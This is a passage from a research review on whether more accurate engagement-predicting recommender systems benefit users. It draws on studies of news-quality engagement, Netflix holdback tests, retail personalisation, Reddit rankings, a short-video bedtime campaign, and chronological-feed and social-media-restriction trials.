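Creators have a reason to lower quality only if worse posts earn more engagement. *Divergent patterns of engagement with partisan and low-quality news* (Mosleh, Allen and Rand, 2025) tested this on nearly 11 million posts, most from January 2024, that linked to news sites. The posts came from X, Bluesky, Truth Social, Gab, GETTR, Mastodon and LinkedIn. Fact-checkers, journalists and academics had rated the quality of the sites. The analysis compared posts by the same user, so differences between users in follower numbers or writing skill can't explain the results.

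On all seven platforms, a user's posts with links to lower-quality sites drew more likes and reshares than the same user's posts with links to higher-quality sites. Across all the platforms, links to the worst sites got about 7% more engagement than links to the best. This difference came more from weak engagement with large, reputable outlets, such as *The New York Times* and Reuters, than from unusually strong engagement with bad ones. High-quality news was still far more common and received more engagement in total.

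Ranking can't be the whole cause, because the pattern was particularly strong on Mastodon, which shows posts in chronological order. Mosleh and colleagues suggest that users may prefer novel, negative or moralising content. People who post on Mastodon can learn from likes and reshares alone that such content is popular.

A ranking algorithm could strengthen this incentive by turning engagement into a larger audience. On X, the only platform with data on views, low quality was linked only a fifth as strongly to views as to engagement, so a creator who wanted views would have gained little by switching to lower-quality sources. The data don't show whether X's algorithm demoted such posts or whether the people who reshared them had few followers. The study also measured what was rewarded but didn't track whether creators changed what they posted over time.

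### How the most active users shape what others see

The posts near the top of a feed can get worse even if creators change nothing, because users' reactions affect what other users see. *Ranking for engagement* (Germano, Gómez and Sobbrio, 2025) models this with a fixed pool of news items about a question with a true answer, such as the net benefit of a vaccine. Items and users' opinions lie at varying distances from the truth. Users can see which side an item is on before they click, and they favour items that are on their own side or near the top. After reading an item, they may like or share it if it is close to their own view.

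The important assumption is that people with extreme views like and share more. In the simplest version, a user at the centre of opinion never does so. The chance of being someone who likes and shares is 39% for a user one standard deviation from the centre and 86% for a user two standard deviations away. The platform ranks items by popularity. A click counts as 1, and a like or share adds $\eta$. In the long run,

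$$\text{clicks on items at position } y \;\propto\; \big(1 + \eta\, h(y)\big)\, f(y)$$

where $f(y)$ is how common such items are and $h(y)$ is how many likes and shares they tend to attract. If $\eta$ is zero, clicks follow the supply of items, most of which are near the truth. As $\eta$ rises, clicks shift towards the items that committed users share.

Germano and colleagues prove that raising $\eta$ increases engagement, misinformation and polarisation. They define misinformation as the average distance between the truth and what people click on, and polarisation as the distance between what the two sides click on. In their simulation, raising $\eta$ from 0 to 100 increased misinformation from 2.4 to 3.6 and polarisation from 1.8 to 2.8.

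If moderate users like and share as often as extreme ones, the result reverses, and a higher $\eta$ raises engagement while lowering misinformation and polarisation. Germano and colleagues consider this case more realistic for sport, entertainment and product reviews than for political news. The main result also assumes that the truth lies at the centre of opinion, so extreme items are wrong by construction. If the truth were far from the centre, the results could change.

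In the extension of the model that comes closest to varying accuracy, the platform works out which side each user is on and gives less weight to clicks from users on the other side. This personalisation increases engagement and polarisation but has no significant effect on misinformation.

Germano and colleagues also tested the prediction about polarisation on surveys from before and after Facebook's 2018 ranking change, which gave more weight to shares and reactions. In Italy, people who used the internet to form political opinions became about 5 percentage points more likely after the change, relative to people who didn't, to place themselves outside the political centre. The overall average was 36%. Their hostility towards opposing parties, relative to their own, also rose by about 0.12 standard deviations. In the US, Facebook users became 4 to 7 points more likely, relative to users of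 other social media, to call themselves very liberal or very conservative. The average was 19%, and one of the four estimates was not statistically significant by the usual standard.

The Italian survey had no question about Facebook, so Germano and colleagues used internet use as a proxy for Facebook use. Italy held an election two months after the change, but the effect remained when they left out January to March 2018. The US surveys took place at irregular intervals, which makes it harder to rule out an earlier trend. Neither survey tested the prediction about misinformation. Facebook changed what its ranking rewarded, so the results are evidence about the ranking weights and provide little evidence about prediction accuracy.

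### Whether better prediction encourages tricks

In the game between creators, the platform either ranks by engagement perfectly or recommends at random. A small extension covers the range in between. Suppose the ranker identifies the more engaging of two acceptable posts with probability $a$ and otherwise picks one at random. Beating the other creator then raises the chance of a recommendation by at most $a$, so creators spend at most $a$ on their posts. If tricks cost half as much as quality and everything else is as before, the recommended post has these averages:

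| Probability $a$ | Quality | Tricks | Engagement | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 | 0 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| 0.75 | 0.04 | 0.85 | 0.89 | 0.19 |
| 1 | 0.14 | 1.06 | 1.19 | 0.08 |

Each gain in accuracy raises engagement and lowers the value to users, so both the weak and the strong claim are true here. Creators start with tricks because they take less effort, and they work on quality only when users would not accept more tricks without it. If the platform ranked by quality instead, the same increase in accuracy would raise the value to users from 1 to 1.67. Greater accuracy makes creators respond more strongly to whatever the ranking rewards. People who propose policies could respond to a welfare measure in the same way.

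This extension assumes that the tricks work on users, but some work only on the ranker. For example, bought likes and strings of popular hashtags can make a post look more engaging than it is. A ranker that predicts real reactions more accurately will stop promoting such posts. Creators who relied on these tricks then have to appeal to users, which they could do with better content or a more provocative headline.

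Better prediction can also make tricks that work on users less useful to creators, if the score penalises predicted complaints heavily enough. Creators would still benefit from tricks that never lead users to complain.

None of these studies compares what creators post under more and less accurate rankers, so it is unclear which effect is larger in practice. Testing a new ranker on 3% of users, as Instagram does, wouldn't show which is, because creators would still earn nearly all of their engagement under the old one. The platform would have to switch whole countries or separate communities to the new ranker at once and wait long enough for creators to notice.

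## Studies that make the recommender more accurate

Leaving creators' responses aside, the most direct evidence on what better predictions do for users comes from Netflix.

### Two months of updates at Netflix

Netflix ran a 60-day holdback experiment on 8,559,252 subscribers from February to April 2025, comparing a frozen recommender with one that received every update the company released. Aridor and colleagues report the results.

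The updates were routine engineering work. Netflix changed the design and training of its ranking models, for instance by having one model predict several reactions at once. It also revised the data that went into them, added specialised rankers for particular parts of the interface, and changed how much weight plays, viewing time and thumbs ratings carry in training. Changing those weights affects what the system optimises for, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of accuracy.

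| Measure | Change relative to the frozen system |
|---|---|
| Days with at least one play | +0.21% |
| Hours viewed | +0.37% |
| Total plays, counting each episode | +0.62% |
| Distinct titles played | +1.2% |
| Titles completed | +1.3% |
| Positive thumbs ratings | +0.57% |

A title counts as completed if the user watched at least 30 minutes of it on the first day, or all of it if it was shorter. The increase was the same with thresholds of 15 and 45 minutes.

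Users' behaviour suggests that prediction accuracy improved, though Aridor and colleagues don't report how much it improved on offline tests. Visits led to a play 0.47% more often, and the share of viewing sessions that began with a recommended title rose by 0.5%. The effects on engagement held steady or grew over the 60 days, so they probably weren't due to the novelty of a changed homepage.

These changes are small because a mature system improves little in two months. Aridor and colleagues cite an estimate that returning to the standard method of ten years ago would cut the number of days with a play by 4%. The two months of updates produced a gain about a twentieth that size.

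Both recommendations and plays moved away from the most popular 5% of titles, mostly towards the next 45%. The least popular half barely gained. Aridor and colleagues suggest this happened because a recommender with too little data on a title recommends hits instead, and a better recommender needs fewer plays to work out who would like a less popular title. If so, much of the new information was about what the worked model calls value rather than pull.

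### Whether the extra titles were worth watching

Users gave more positive ratings in total, but the share of plays they rated positively fell slightly, as did the share they watched for at least 30 minutes. The shares watched for at least 15 minutes and at least 45 minutes didn't change measurably, and neither did the share of negative ratings.

Suppose a subscriber used to watch 100 titles and rate 20 of them positively. With the average changes, the subscriber now watches 101.2 titles and rates 20.11 positively, so the share rated positively falls from 20% to 19.9%. One explanation is that the first 100 titles were as good as before and the additional 1.2 earned positive ratings about half as often. In that case, the subscriber lost nothing on the first 100 and enjoyed some of the additional ones. But the totals would be the same if the additional titles were as good as the rest and the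 new system had replaced a few of the original 100 with worse ones.

Aridor and colleagues favour the first explanation, that marginal titles bring down the average, as they can in the model. In their data, the more titles a user has already played, the lower the next one's ratings and completion tend to be. Users who watch more would therefore tend to have a lower average, even with equally good recommendations.

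To test this, Aridor and colleagues compared the first title that users in each group played, then the second, and so on. But better recommendations lead more people to reach, say, a twentieth title, and the frozen group has no counterpart to these extra viewers. The researchers therefore calculated bounds by removing the extra viewers from the comparison, assuming first that they were the most satisfied people in the updated group and then that they were the least satisfied. The resulting ranges didn't consistently show whether the newly chosen titles were better or worse, so the marginal-title explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it.

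The results give little support to the strong claim, because users found more titles that they finished and liked. Whether the results support the weak claim depends on how one measures engagement. Positive ratings grew faster than hours viewed but more slowly than distinct titles played, so the gap could have narrowed or widened.

All the authors worked at Netflix during the project, which is one reason for caution about the favorable results. The recommender also trains on thumbs ratings, among other signals, so a rise in positive ratings is partly a rise in something it was optimized for. Nobody asked subscribers how satisfied they were, how they slept or whether they regretted an evening's viewing. Netflix also charges a subscription and uses engagement as a proxy for whether members will stay, so it probably has less reason to maximize viewing time than a service funded by advertising.

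### What accuracy is worth to shoppers

Economists can put a money value on better recommendations in online shopping. They usually estimate consumer surplus, the difference between the most that buyers would have paid and what they paid. In models of online search, they also subtract the effort of searching.

In *Balancing User Privacy and Personalization*, Korganbekova and Zuber (2024) used this approach to study what happens when predictions get worse. The Safari browser can delete a site's record of a shopper after seven days of inactivity. To imitate this, they took data from Wayfair, an online furniture retailer, and removed all browsing history more than a week old. They retrained Wayfair's ranking algorithm on what remained and simulated how shoppers would view, click and buy under the new rankings.

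With less data, the algorithm's prediction accuracy fell by nearly 50%, and consumer welfare fell from $25 to $18. The losses were largest for shoppers who were sensitive to price and found searching burdensome. They saw fewer relevant products, so they left sooner or bought something that suited them less. The algorithm also recommended popular products more, and smaller sellers lost 8.6% of their revenue.

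The simulation uses preferences estimated from a Wayfair experiment that turned personalisation off for some shoppers. In that experiment, shoppers with personalised rankings were 10% less likely to return what they bought. Returns are useful evidence because shoppers decide on them after the product arrives, when they know more about its value than when they clicked. Zuber works at Wayfair, but returns are measured independently of the model, which makes it harder to dismiss the gains as a product of the model's assumptions.

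A retailer might also use its predictions to promote the products that earn it the most. Donnelly, Kanodia and Morozov (2023), in *Welfare Effects of Personalized Rankings*, tested for this at another large online retailer, using data from an experiment that compared personalised rankings with a single bestseller list. Shoppers searched more and bought more with personalised rankings. The researchers inferred the retailer's aims from its rankings and found that the algorithm gave some weight to profitability. Even so, personalisation substantially increased consumer surplus, because the steering towards profitable products was too mild to cancel out the benefit of more relevant ones. In the model of glossy products by Acemoglu and colleagues, by contrast, a platform with better information can leave shoppers worse off.

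Personalisation can also hurt shoppers if sellers change their prices in response. Kaye simulated hotel bookings using rankers with increasingly detailed information about each traveller. Personalisation raised consumer surplus by 2.3% of booking revenue when room prices were fixed, but left travellers worse off once hotels adjusted their prices. This harm comes from pricing rather than a flawed proxy, since rankings can match people with hotels they like and still weaken price competition.

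All these estimates of value are based mainly on what people buy, so an impulse purchase the shopper later regrets counts as a benefit unless the shopper returns it.

### News credibility when a feed learns each user's tastes

A more accurate recommender can make things worse for many users even if the average outcome stays the same. *Personalized Rankings and User Engagement* (Moehring, 2023) examines this in Reddit's largest politics community, where people share news articles and comment on them.

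Reddit's default ranking at the time scored each post by its votes and age, without making predictions about individual users. A post needed ten times as many net votes to match the score of one that was 12.5 hours newer. Because the formula was public, Moehring could compare posts with nearly equal scores, where small differences decided which came first. Moving from second place to first raised new comments by about 44%.

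Moehring used these position effects in a model of commenting. The chance that a user comments on a post is the chance that they see it, which depends on its position, multiplied by the chance that they comment once they have seen it. The chance of commenting on a seen post depends on how well the publisher's political slant and credibility match the user's tastes, and on how much discussion the post attracts from users in general. The credibility scores combine ratings from six organisations.

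The simulation then reordered the top 25 posts in several ways. One version sorted them by the average predicted chance of a comment and showed everyone the same order. Another sorted them for each user by that user's own predicted chance of commenting. Both versions optimised for comments, but the personalised one used more information about each user, so the two differ almost only in accuracy.

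| Ranking | Engagement, relative to Reddit's own ranking | Average share of engagement with high-credibility publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit's own | 0 | 79.0% |
| Maximises comments, same order for everyone | +20.8% | 79.9% |
| Maximises comments, personalised | +22.8% | 79.0% |
| Maximises comments on high-credibility publishers, personalised | +16.6% | 90.0% |

On average, personalised engagement ranking left credibility unchanged from Reddit's own formula. But the share of engagement with high-credibility publishers fell for 41.3% of users, for some by more than 10 percentage points. The largest declines were among people who already engaged with less credible publishers. Most other users saw a modest improvement. The ranking that showed everyone the same order hardly changed anyone's share, so personalisation caused the differences between users.

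The model covers only very active users, who had each commented on at least 25 articles in the sampled hours. To check the result on a broader group, Moehring trained a simpler recommender on comments from more than 500,000 users and applied it to about 180,000. This recommender also suggested better publishers to most people and worse ones to a substantial minority.

This is proxy damage if credible news is the value that matters. Moehring chose credibility because advertisers, employees and policymakers care about it, and didn't ask users what they wanted. A user who prefers an unreliable site gets more of what their behaviour suggests they want, even if that leaves them or other voters less informed. The simulation holds tastes and the supply of articles fixed, and it reorders only posts that had already reached the first page.

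Moehring also simulated a credibility-aware ranking, which multiplies the predicted chance of a comment by $1-\lambda$ for publishers with low credibility. With $\lambda = 0.5$, an article from such a publisher must be twice as likely to draw a comment to rank equally with one from a credible publisher. With $\lambda = 1$, the ranking counts only comments on articles from credible publishers (the last row of the table). This reduces engagement by 5.0% compared with the personalised ranking and improves the least credible news diets the most. An intermediate setting raises the average share of credible publishers by 6.8 percentage points and reduces engagement by 2.0%.

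Giving up personalisation would reduce engagement about as much as the intermediate setting, but would raise the share by only 0.9 points. Accurate predictions of each user's comments therefore let a platform promote credible news with less loss of engagement, because it can find the credible articles that each user is likely to discuss. For this reason, Moehring argues that laws giving users the right to opt out of personalisation may target the wrong part of the system.

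### A sleep reminder that kept people up

The clearest conflict between better matching and users' interests comes from a campaign meant to help users. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms had 28 celebrities record friendly messages, most under 30 seconds long, telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026) analysed the campaign's effects in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*.

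The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to the campaign, which lasted about a week. When one of them opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking system added a bonus to the scores of the reminder videos until the user had received one. Luo and colleagues followed 100,000 users from the campaign group and 100,000 others.

Late-night use rose by 14.75% in the campaign group during that week, and total use rose by 2.18%. A typical user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so the rise in total use is a little over two minutes a day. Total use remained 0.8% to 1.0% higher for another six weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign.

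Luo and colleagues argue that the campaign gave the recommender new data about users' tastes. If a system underestimates a user's interest in celebrity videos, it rarely shows them, so it collects little data that could correct the mistake. The bonus made the system show these videos more often. When users watched them, the system had evidence that they liked this sort of content, and it adjusted their feeds after the bonus had ended. Besbes and colleagues describe a similar problem in their model, where a platform fails to discover niche tastes because it doesn't experiment enough.

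The feeds changed in ways that fit this account. In the eight weeks after the campaign, recommendations shifted towards categories that celebrity fans also tend to watch. Games, for example, rose from about 3.9% to 4.1% of recommended videos, while the shares of books and cars fell. In almost every category, users also became more likely to watch what the system recommended, which suggests it was choosing better videos within each category too.

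The reminders may instead have worked as advertisements, either for celebrity content or for the platform itself. If they had advertised celebrity content, users should have become more willing to watch mainly related videos, but the increase was spread across categories. Viewing of live streams, which the short-video ranking doesn't control, showed no measurable change, which is evidence against a general rise in attachment to the app. Luo and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out advertising entirely.

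Other parts of the evidence are weaker. The researchers expected the recommender to learn most about people who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates were consistent with this, but the differences between groups were not statistically significant. The size of the effect is also hard to explain. Only 18.5% of the campaign group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the other users. If the whole effect came through the people who saw a reminder because of the bonus, their late-night use nearly doubled during the campaign week. That is a large effect for one short clip on a service that already recommends about 400 videos a day to a typical user.

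If the learning account is right, a more accurate picture of users' tastes increased the behaviour that the platform had set out to reduce for the sake of their health. Lost sleep would harm users, and the extra viewing might outweigh that harm only if they valued the viewing highly. But Luo and colleagues measured neither sleep nor satisfaction, and they leave the effect on welfare open. The experiment therefore shows how proxy damage could happen but doesn't establish that it did.

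### How close engagement is to value in each setting

The gains from accuracy look most secure where engaging takes money or time and the user has time to judge the item. Somebody who buys a sofa pays for it, lives with it and can send it back. A Netflix viewer picks a title and then spends half an hour or more watching it. Both actions take a fair amount of commitment, so predicting them well requires a good deal of information about what people value.

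Commenting on political news takes only a minute or two, and people often do it out of anger. In Moehring's study, about 51% of users' comments on Reddit were classified as negative in tone. Just over half of the users were more likely to be negative on the posts they were most inclined to comment on. For them, predicting comments more accurately partly means predicting annoyance more accurately.

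Watching short videos involves even less of a decision, because the next one starts as soon as the user swipes. A typical user of the Chinese platform watches about 120 videos a day for at least five seconds each.

However, these differences between services are partly due to what researchers measured. The shopping studies calculate surplus from purchases, which assumes that choices reflect value. The Reddit study evaluates articles with outside ratings that many of the users might reject, and the short-video study doesn't measure value. The contrast could be much smaller if researchers assessed Netflix by its viewers' sleep, or short videos by how many their viewers enjoyed.

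## Experiments that remove personalisation or the service itself

If accurate predictions harm users, people should be better off when their feed stops using such predictions. Researchers can test this without a platform's help by paying people to log out, change a setting or delete an app. They can also ask participants about their mood, sleep and concentration, which the researchers at Netflix and on the Chinese short-video platform didn't do. However, participants know what they have given up, and the change is far larger than any software update.

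### Short videos without a personal feed

*Algorithm-driven Personalization and Digital Addiction* reports a four-week experiment by the economist Juanjuan Meng and colleagues on Douyin, the Chinese counterpart of TikTok. One group used the app as usual, another gave up personalised recommendations, and a third gave up the app. Compared with the usual-use group, people who had gone without personalisation used Douyin less after the four weeks, rated their efficiency at work or study higher, and thought worse of the app. Those who had given up the app showed no significant change in use afterwards, but they reported worse mental health. Cognitive ability and political polarisation didn't change in either group.

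One possible explanation is that short videos give people some company or relief, while personalisation mainly makes them watch for longer, but the evidence for this is thin. The abstract gives the direction of each effect but not its size, and the groups were probably small. *A Field Experiment on Douyin Usage* (Gao, 2022), a registered trial with the same design, planned for 75 people per group. By a standard calculation, comparing two groups of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.46 standard deviations, which would be a large effect for four weeks of different videos. With so many outcomes, one or two of the significant results could also be due to chance.

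A larger trial ran from December 2024 to January 2025. Gao (2025), in *A Field Experiment on Douyin (TikTok)*, planned for 250 people per group, enough to detect differences of about 0.25 standard deviations. The registry entry lists no results.

In the plan for this trial, *Algorithmic Personalization and Digital Addiction* by Gao, Gao and colleagues, "no personalisation" meant that participants logged out of their accounts and could watch only as guests, for an extra 10 yuan a week. A program checked eight times a day whether their accounts were online, and screenshots of their phones' screen-time reports showed how long they spent on each app. Guests lose the accounts they follow as well as the personalised predictions. When they log back in, the recommender is missing four weeks of their data. If they then watch less, they may have broken a habit, or the feed may have become worse at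 choosing videos for them. Gao and colleagues planned to ask participants whether the recommendations had got worse.

TikTok allows a cleaner test in the European Union, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to offer a feed that isn't based on profiling, so users can turn personalisation off and keep their accounts. A conference talk, *Lessons Learned from a Field Experiment on TikTok's Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), described a pre-registered experiment with 700 users, some of whom turned personalisation off for two weeks. *What Tiktok Personalization Reveals About Human-Ai Interaction* (Masciantonio and Gugushvili, 2025) appears to report the results of this experiment, with 612 participants. Turning personalisation off significantly reduced problematic use, meaning use that people struggle to control. It had no measurable effect on mental health or on hostility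 between political camps.

If the two groups were about equal in size, the trial could reliably detect an effect on mental health of about 0.23 standard deviations or more. The result is therefore evidence against a large harm from personalisation over two weeks, but a small harm could have gone undetected.

In a smaller study of 88 TikTok users, *For you vs. for everyone* (2025), participants spent a week with their normal feed and then a week with a less personalised one. In the second week they opened the app less often, spent less time on it and controlled their use better, but they enjoyed the app less. Everyone had the two feeds in the same order, so the daily surveys and screenshots may have caused some of the change.

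These results are mixed evidence for the strong claim. Lower enjoyment suggests the personalised feed was choosing videos people liked, and better self-control suggests it was also getting them to watch more than they intended. The model by Kleinberg and colleagues allows for both, because content can become more valuable and more moreish at the same time.

*The Impact of Algorithmic Recommendation on Time Preference*, by Gong and Li, reports laboratory and field experiments in which turning off personalised short-video recommendations made young adults more patient, meaning more willing to wait for a larger reward. The effect was concentrated among men, which Gong and Li attribute to men's preference for more stimulating videos. Impatience could harm people's finances or health later on, and a survey of their current mood would not detect it.

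### Chronological feeds on Facebook, Instagram and X

Andrew Guess and colleagues ran the largest chronological-feed experiments in cooperation with Meta, during the 2020 US election. According to Princeton's School of Public and International Affairs (Princeton SPIA, 2023), 23,000 Facebook users and 21,000 Instagram users took part between October and December. Some received their feeds in reverse chronological order, and the rest kept the usual ranking. People with chronological feeds spent substantially less time on the platforms. They saw more political and untrustworthy content on both platforms, and less uncivil content on Facebook. Their political attitudes and polarisation didn't change detectably.

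So the old ranking showed people less from untrustworthy sources than a feed of the newest posts did, but it showed Facebook users more insults. Whether the switch improved the feed depends on which of these matters more. The experiment is also six years old, and both platforms have since changed their rankings a great deal.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar experiment, run without the platform's cooperation. In summer 2023 the researchers paid 4,965 active US users to keep to either the ranked For You tab or the chronological Following tab for about seven weeks. About three quarters of participants had previously used the ranked feed, and the others had chosen the chronological one. The researchers could therefore study what happens when people start using a ranked feed and when they stop.

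Some participants also installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. The two feeds differed in these ways:

| | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
|---|---|---|
| Average likes per post | 2,781 | 13,212 |
| Posts from news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| Posts from political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| Posts from entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% |
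| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% |

People who switched from the chronological to the ranked feed became more engaged, by 0.14 standard deviations. Their views on policy and current events became more conservative, by 0.12 standard deviations. For example, they were 5.5 percentage points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. People who switched the other way showed no comparable change in their views, and their engagement fell by a statistically insignificant 0.06 standard deviations. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility towards the other party.

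Gauthier and colleagues trace this asymmetry partly to the accounts people follow. Users who tried the ranked feed began following conservative activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. People who left the ranked feed kept following the accounts they had found through it. However, the two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so they may also have differed in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

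If a feed has already changed whom people follow or what they think, an experiment that switches it off for a few weeks won't undo that. So the lack of effects in the 2020 experiments doesn't show that the rankings on Facebook and Instagram never had any.

Wellbeing is a more relevant measure of proxy damage than political opinion, because a shift in opinion isn't in itself a loss to the user. Wellbeing, which the survey assessed with questions about life satisfaction, didn't change significantly when the ranking was switched on or off. Based on 95% confidence intervals calculated from the published estimates and p-values, switching the ranking on could have lowered wellbeing by at most about 0.10 standard deviations, and switching it off could have raised it by at most about 0.03. These figures are averages over everyone in each group, including the 10 to 15% who didn't keep to their assigned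 feed.

For users who started on the chronological feed, engagement rose, but there was no sign that life satisfaction did. This fits the weak claim better than the strong one, since extra engagement without extra value widens the proxy gap. But life satisfaction is an imprecise measure of a feed's value, because a user could see a dozen better posts a day and still rate their life as a whole the same.

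### Instagram's objection to an Australian bill

Chronological feeds are now a political issue in Australia, where the government has drafted a Digital Duty of Care bill. Hutchinson (2026), in *Will removing algorithmic sorting improve social media?*, describes a plan to make algorithmic ranking opt-in. Constantin (2026), in *Instagram's head says engagement falls by half without the algorithm*, describes a duty to prompt users to turn ranking off. Either version would probably give far more people a chronological feed than have one now.

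Adam Mosseri, the head of Instagram, replied at a press briefing on 10 September 2026 that engagement can fall by as much as 50% on a chronological feed and that satisfaction scores drop sharply, because posts from companies, brands and publishers crowd out other posts. The proposal was still in dispute in late October. Hutchinson (2026) reports in *Australia's proposed algorithmic opt-out gets pushback* that Mosseri and the commentator Michael Shellenberger had separately objected to parts of it.

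The fall in engagement doesn't help Mosseri's case much. As Constantin points out, the bill's supporters regard heavy use as the problem, so a 50% drop is what they want. The size of the drop may also depend on the platform and the time. On X, it was small enough to be due to chance. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) simulated the same switch to a chronological feed using records of who had retweeted whom, and engagement rose in about a third of the months.

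The fall in satisfaction is more important because it reflects what users said about the service rather than what they did on it. If Instagram assigned people to the two feeds at random and satisfaction fell as sharply as Mosseri says, users didn't find the ranked feed worse. That would be hard to reconcile with a simple version of the strong claim, that prediction makes a feed less pleasant to use.

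A satisfaction score can't show whether the time was well spent, however. In the earlier example with gripping documentaries, where each item costs the user one unit of time, suppose that removing the ranking lowers moreishness from 0.8 to 0:

| Average per session | Ranked feed | Chronological feed |
|---|---|---|
| Items viewed | 6.0 | 2.0 |
| Enjoyment | 6.2 | 3.0 |
| Value of the time used | 6.0 | 2.0 |
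| Net value to the user | 0.2 | 1.0 |

Satisfaction, measured by asking users how much they enjoyed the session, would halve, and engagement would fall by two thirds. The user would still be five times better off, because they would gain four units of time. A survey about the app would miss this gain unless it included a question about whether people wished they had spent less time there. The 88 TikTok users who enjoyed the app less and controlled their use better may have been in a similar position.

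The score also depends on who answers and when. Surveys inside an app reach only people who open it, so they miss people who gave up in annoyance and people who were happy to find something else to do. Most people also chose which accounts to follow while a ranker was hiding most of the posts. Someone who follows 40 shops for the occasional discount will find a chronological feed full of shops on the first day, but might give it a better score after a month of unfollowing them. Constantin adds that professional accounts post so much because the ranked feed rewarded them for it, which would take even longer to change.

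### Leaving the service or spending less time on it

Trials in which people stop using a service altogether can show how much harm a better feed might prevent. If people are no happier without the service, it is hard to argue that its feed is making them much unhappier, unless the service's other benefits offset that harm.

In 2018, Hunt Allcott and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for the four weeks before the US midterm elections. Those who did reported slightly better wellbeing, and their political views became less polarised. A larger study of 19,857 Facebook users, with eight Meta researchers among its 27 authors, found small improvements in mood. A viral post on X called these results shocking. Reason's *No, That Viral Study Doesn't Show You Can Improve Your Mental Health* (2025) argues that they are little evidence that social media harms its users.

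The people who quit Douyin felt worse. They may have missed something they valued, or needed more than four weeks to find other ways to relax. ScienceBlog reports that a 2026 review of 40 randomised experiments on restricting social media found average effects close to zero, and that people in several of the studies also felt worse after cutting back. Many of the restrictions lasted a week or less, and no experiment included anyone under 16.

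Four experiments on daily social media time limits, published in *Clinical Psychological Science* in December 2026, show that it is hard to get people to comply. The Association for Psychological Science's *For Young Adults, Limiting Social Media Use Doesn't Improve Well-Being* describes them as an attempt to repeat a 2018 study in which students limited Facebook, Snapchat and Instagram to 10 minutes each per day. In that study, loneliness fell, as did depression among students who were highly depressed at the start.

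The first three of the new experiments involved 644 iPhone users under 30, who averaged nearly three hours of social media a day. The researchers asked some of them to limit their use, usually to 30 minutes a day, for three weeks. Of the 346 people with a limit who provided later data, only 10% stayed under 30 minutes in any week. In the fourth experiment, with 229 people, the researchers raised the limit to an hour and sent daily reminders. More than half of those with the limit didn't meet it on any of the 21 days, and only two people met it every day. Dolan (2026), in *Does limiting Instagram and TikTok actually improve mental health?*, reports no improvement across more than 870 participants.

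Because so few people kept to the limit, the comparison between groups can't show what a large cut in use would do. If keeping to the limit raised wellbeing by half a standard deviation and one person in ten kept to it, the group's average would rise by only 0.05 standard deviations, far too little for experiments of this size to detect. The people who did cut back reported no greater improvement than those who carried on as usual, but there were few of them, and they may have differed from the others in other ways.

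People cut back their use when they are paid to or can set their own limits. The Hamilton Project's *Digital addiction* (2026) describes an experiment by Allcott, Gentzkow and Song with 1,933 participants. Some could earn $2.50 for each hour they cut from their use over three weeks. Others got a phone feature that let them set daily limits for each app, which they usually couldn't override straight away. According to the Hamilton Project, reducing use made people less likely to lose sleep because of their phones or to use them for longer than intended, and modestly improved their overall wellbeing. Participants were also willing to pay to keep the limit feature after the experiment.

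These people are willing to put money behind their stated wish, but they act against it once they open the app. This is good evidence that engagement overstates how much social media people want. It doesn't show how much of the excess use comes from accurate prediction, because people can also lose track of time on a service that predicts very little.

Teenagers in the UK government's *Social media restriction pilots* (2026) also found a daily limit impractical. The 15-minute cap had the lowest compliance of the three restrictions tested, partly because it cut people off mid-conversation, and more participants kept to a full removal of the apps. Some of those without the apps described better concentration and more time with their families, but removal also disrupted social lives the most, and many thought it too strict to keep up. These findings come from interviews with 13- to 17-year-olds,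 not from a comparison with a control group, so they are better evidence of which restrictions teenagers can tolerate than of what effects the restrictions have.

### How removal differs from a small change in accuracy

Each of these trials changes several things at once. Someone who leaves the For You tab on X loses both the predictions and most of the entertainment posts from strangers, and sees more than twice the share of news. Someone who deletes an app loses contact with some friends and gains an hour or more a day. If they sleep better, the cause may be the extra hour, and any other absorbing app could have disrupted their sleep just as much. A more accurate ranker, by contrast, replaces a few of the posts and leaves in place the service, the accounts and users' habit of opening it.

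The size of the change also matters, because effects on use aren't proportional to it. Luo and colleagues estimate that deactivating Facebook or switching to a chronological feed reduces use and engagement by roughly 20 to 50%. Their own campaign of bedtime reminders affected at most one in 400 of the videos a user received, yet total use rose by about 2%. Dividing the effect of removing the whole feed by 400 would not have predicted that increase.

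Individual trials also miss any effect that ranking has on what creators post, as *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* points out about the 2020 experiments.

Even a perfect removal trial could give the wrong answer about the next upgrade. In the earlier example where value peaks at a moderate level of engagement, one can calculate how far the top-ranked post falls short of the best possible value on average:

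| Correlation between predicted and actual engagement | Average shortfall in value |
|---|---|
| 0 (random choice) | 3.25 |
| 0.69 | 0.66 |
| 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 1.00 | 1.20 |

Suppose a platform has reached 0.90 and researchers replace some users' personalised feeds with a random selection. Those users would be much worse off, so the platform could fairly say that personalisation benefits people. But its last few upgrades, from 0.69 to 0.90, would have made the feed worse, and further upgrades would make it worse still.

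An upgrade can also help the users of a service that harms them overall. A feed that keeps people up for an extra hour every night might do them more harm than good, so they would be better off without it. But an upgrade that found them better videos for the same hour would still leave them better off than before the upgrade.

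## Audits that compare feeds with what users say they want

The trials above track people's mood, habits or opinions after a large change to their feeds, so they can't show whether individual posts were worth seeing. In an audit, researchers copy the posts a ranked feed shows a user and those the same user would have seen without predictions, then compare both sets with what the user says they want. Audits don't require participants to give anything up or the platform to cooperate.

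### Users' ratings of ranked and chronological tweets

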